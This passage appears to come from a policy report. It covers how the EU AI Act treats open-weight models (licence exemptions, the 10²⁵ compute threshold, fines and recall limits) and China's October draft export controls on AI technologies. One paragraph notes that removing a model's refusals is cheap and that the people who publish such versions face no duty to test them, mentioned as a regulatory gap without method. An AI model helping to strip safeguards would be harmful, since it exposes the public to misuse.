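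To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude licences that limit use to research, cap the number of users or require separate commercial agreements. Kimi K3's licence therefore probably doesn't qualify, because large hosts need an agreement with Moonshot, while GLM-5.2's MIT licence does. The guidelines accept narrow and proportionate safety restrictions, which makes them more lenient than the Open Source Definition towards licences like StarCoder's.

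The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can classify models below this threshold on other grounds. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is below the threshold. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, against 32 billion for K2.5, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 1.9 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. The amount of computation is only a rough sign of danger, though. GLM-5.3, for example, became far better at hacking than GLM-5.2 through further training of the same base model.

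Some of the duties for systemic risk are harder to apply to open weights than others. A developer can test an open model before release as thoroughly as a closed one. But protecting the weights from theft is useful only until they are published, and tracking serious incidents after that depends on other people reporting them. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw or recall a model. Hugging Face could take down the files, but the order would not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded.

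Under the guidelines, people who modify a model take on the developer's duties only if their own training uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. Removing a model's refusals costs a few thousand dollars and uses far less computing than that. The high threshold exempts small companies that fine-tune a model for legitimate work, but under these rules a person who publishes a version without safeguards also has no duty to test it. The Act does not regulate purely personal use.

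### China's draft export controls

China has promoted open weights but may now restrict the export of some of them. The House committees cite a State Council directive to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and they interpret the policy as an attempt to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Graham Webster of Stanford, cited by The Next Web, says China's domestic rules focus more on political content and social stability than on cyber or biological misuse. By July 2026 Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions that could cover open-weight models, as Uren noted in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026).

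China's draft export controls, released on 16 October, list 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The controls would cover deploying a restricted model on computers abroad, but not using one through a website, app or API. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

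The exemption reflects the fact that a government cannot recall models people have already downloaded, such as K3 and GLM-5.3, which were public before the draft appeared. A licence could matter at a new model's first release, before anyone has downloaded it. The simplified procedure suggests that Beijing does not want to stop such releases in general, but it would let officials hold back a particular model, either because it is dangerous or because it is too valuable to give to competitors.

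The exception for APIs also favours closed products. A Chinese company could sell foreigners access to a restricted model without giving them the weights, which would keep the revenue and control of the model in China. So far the draft has not stopped major releases. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nineteen days after the draft appeared.
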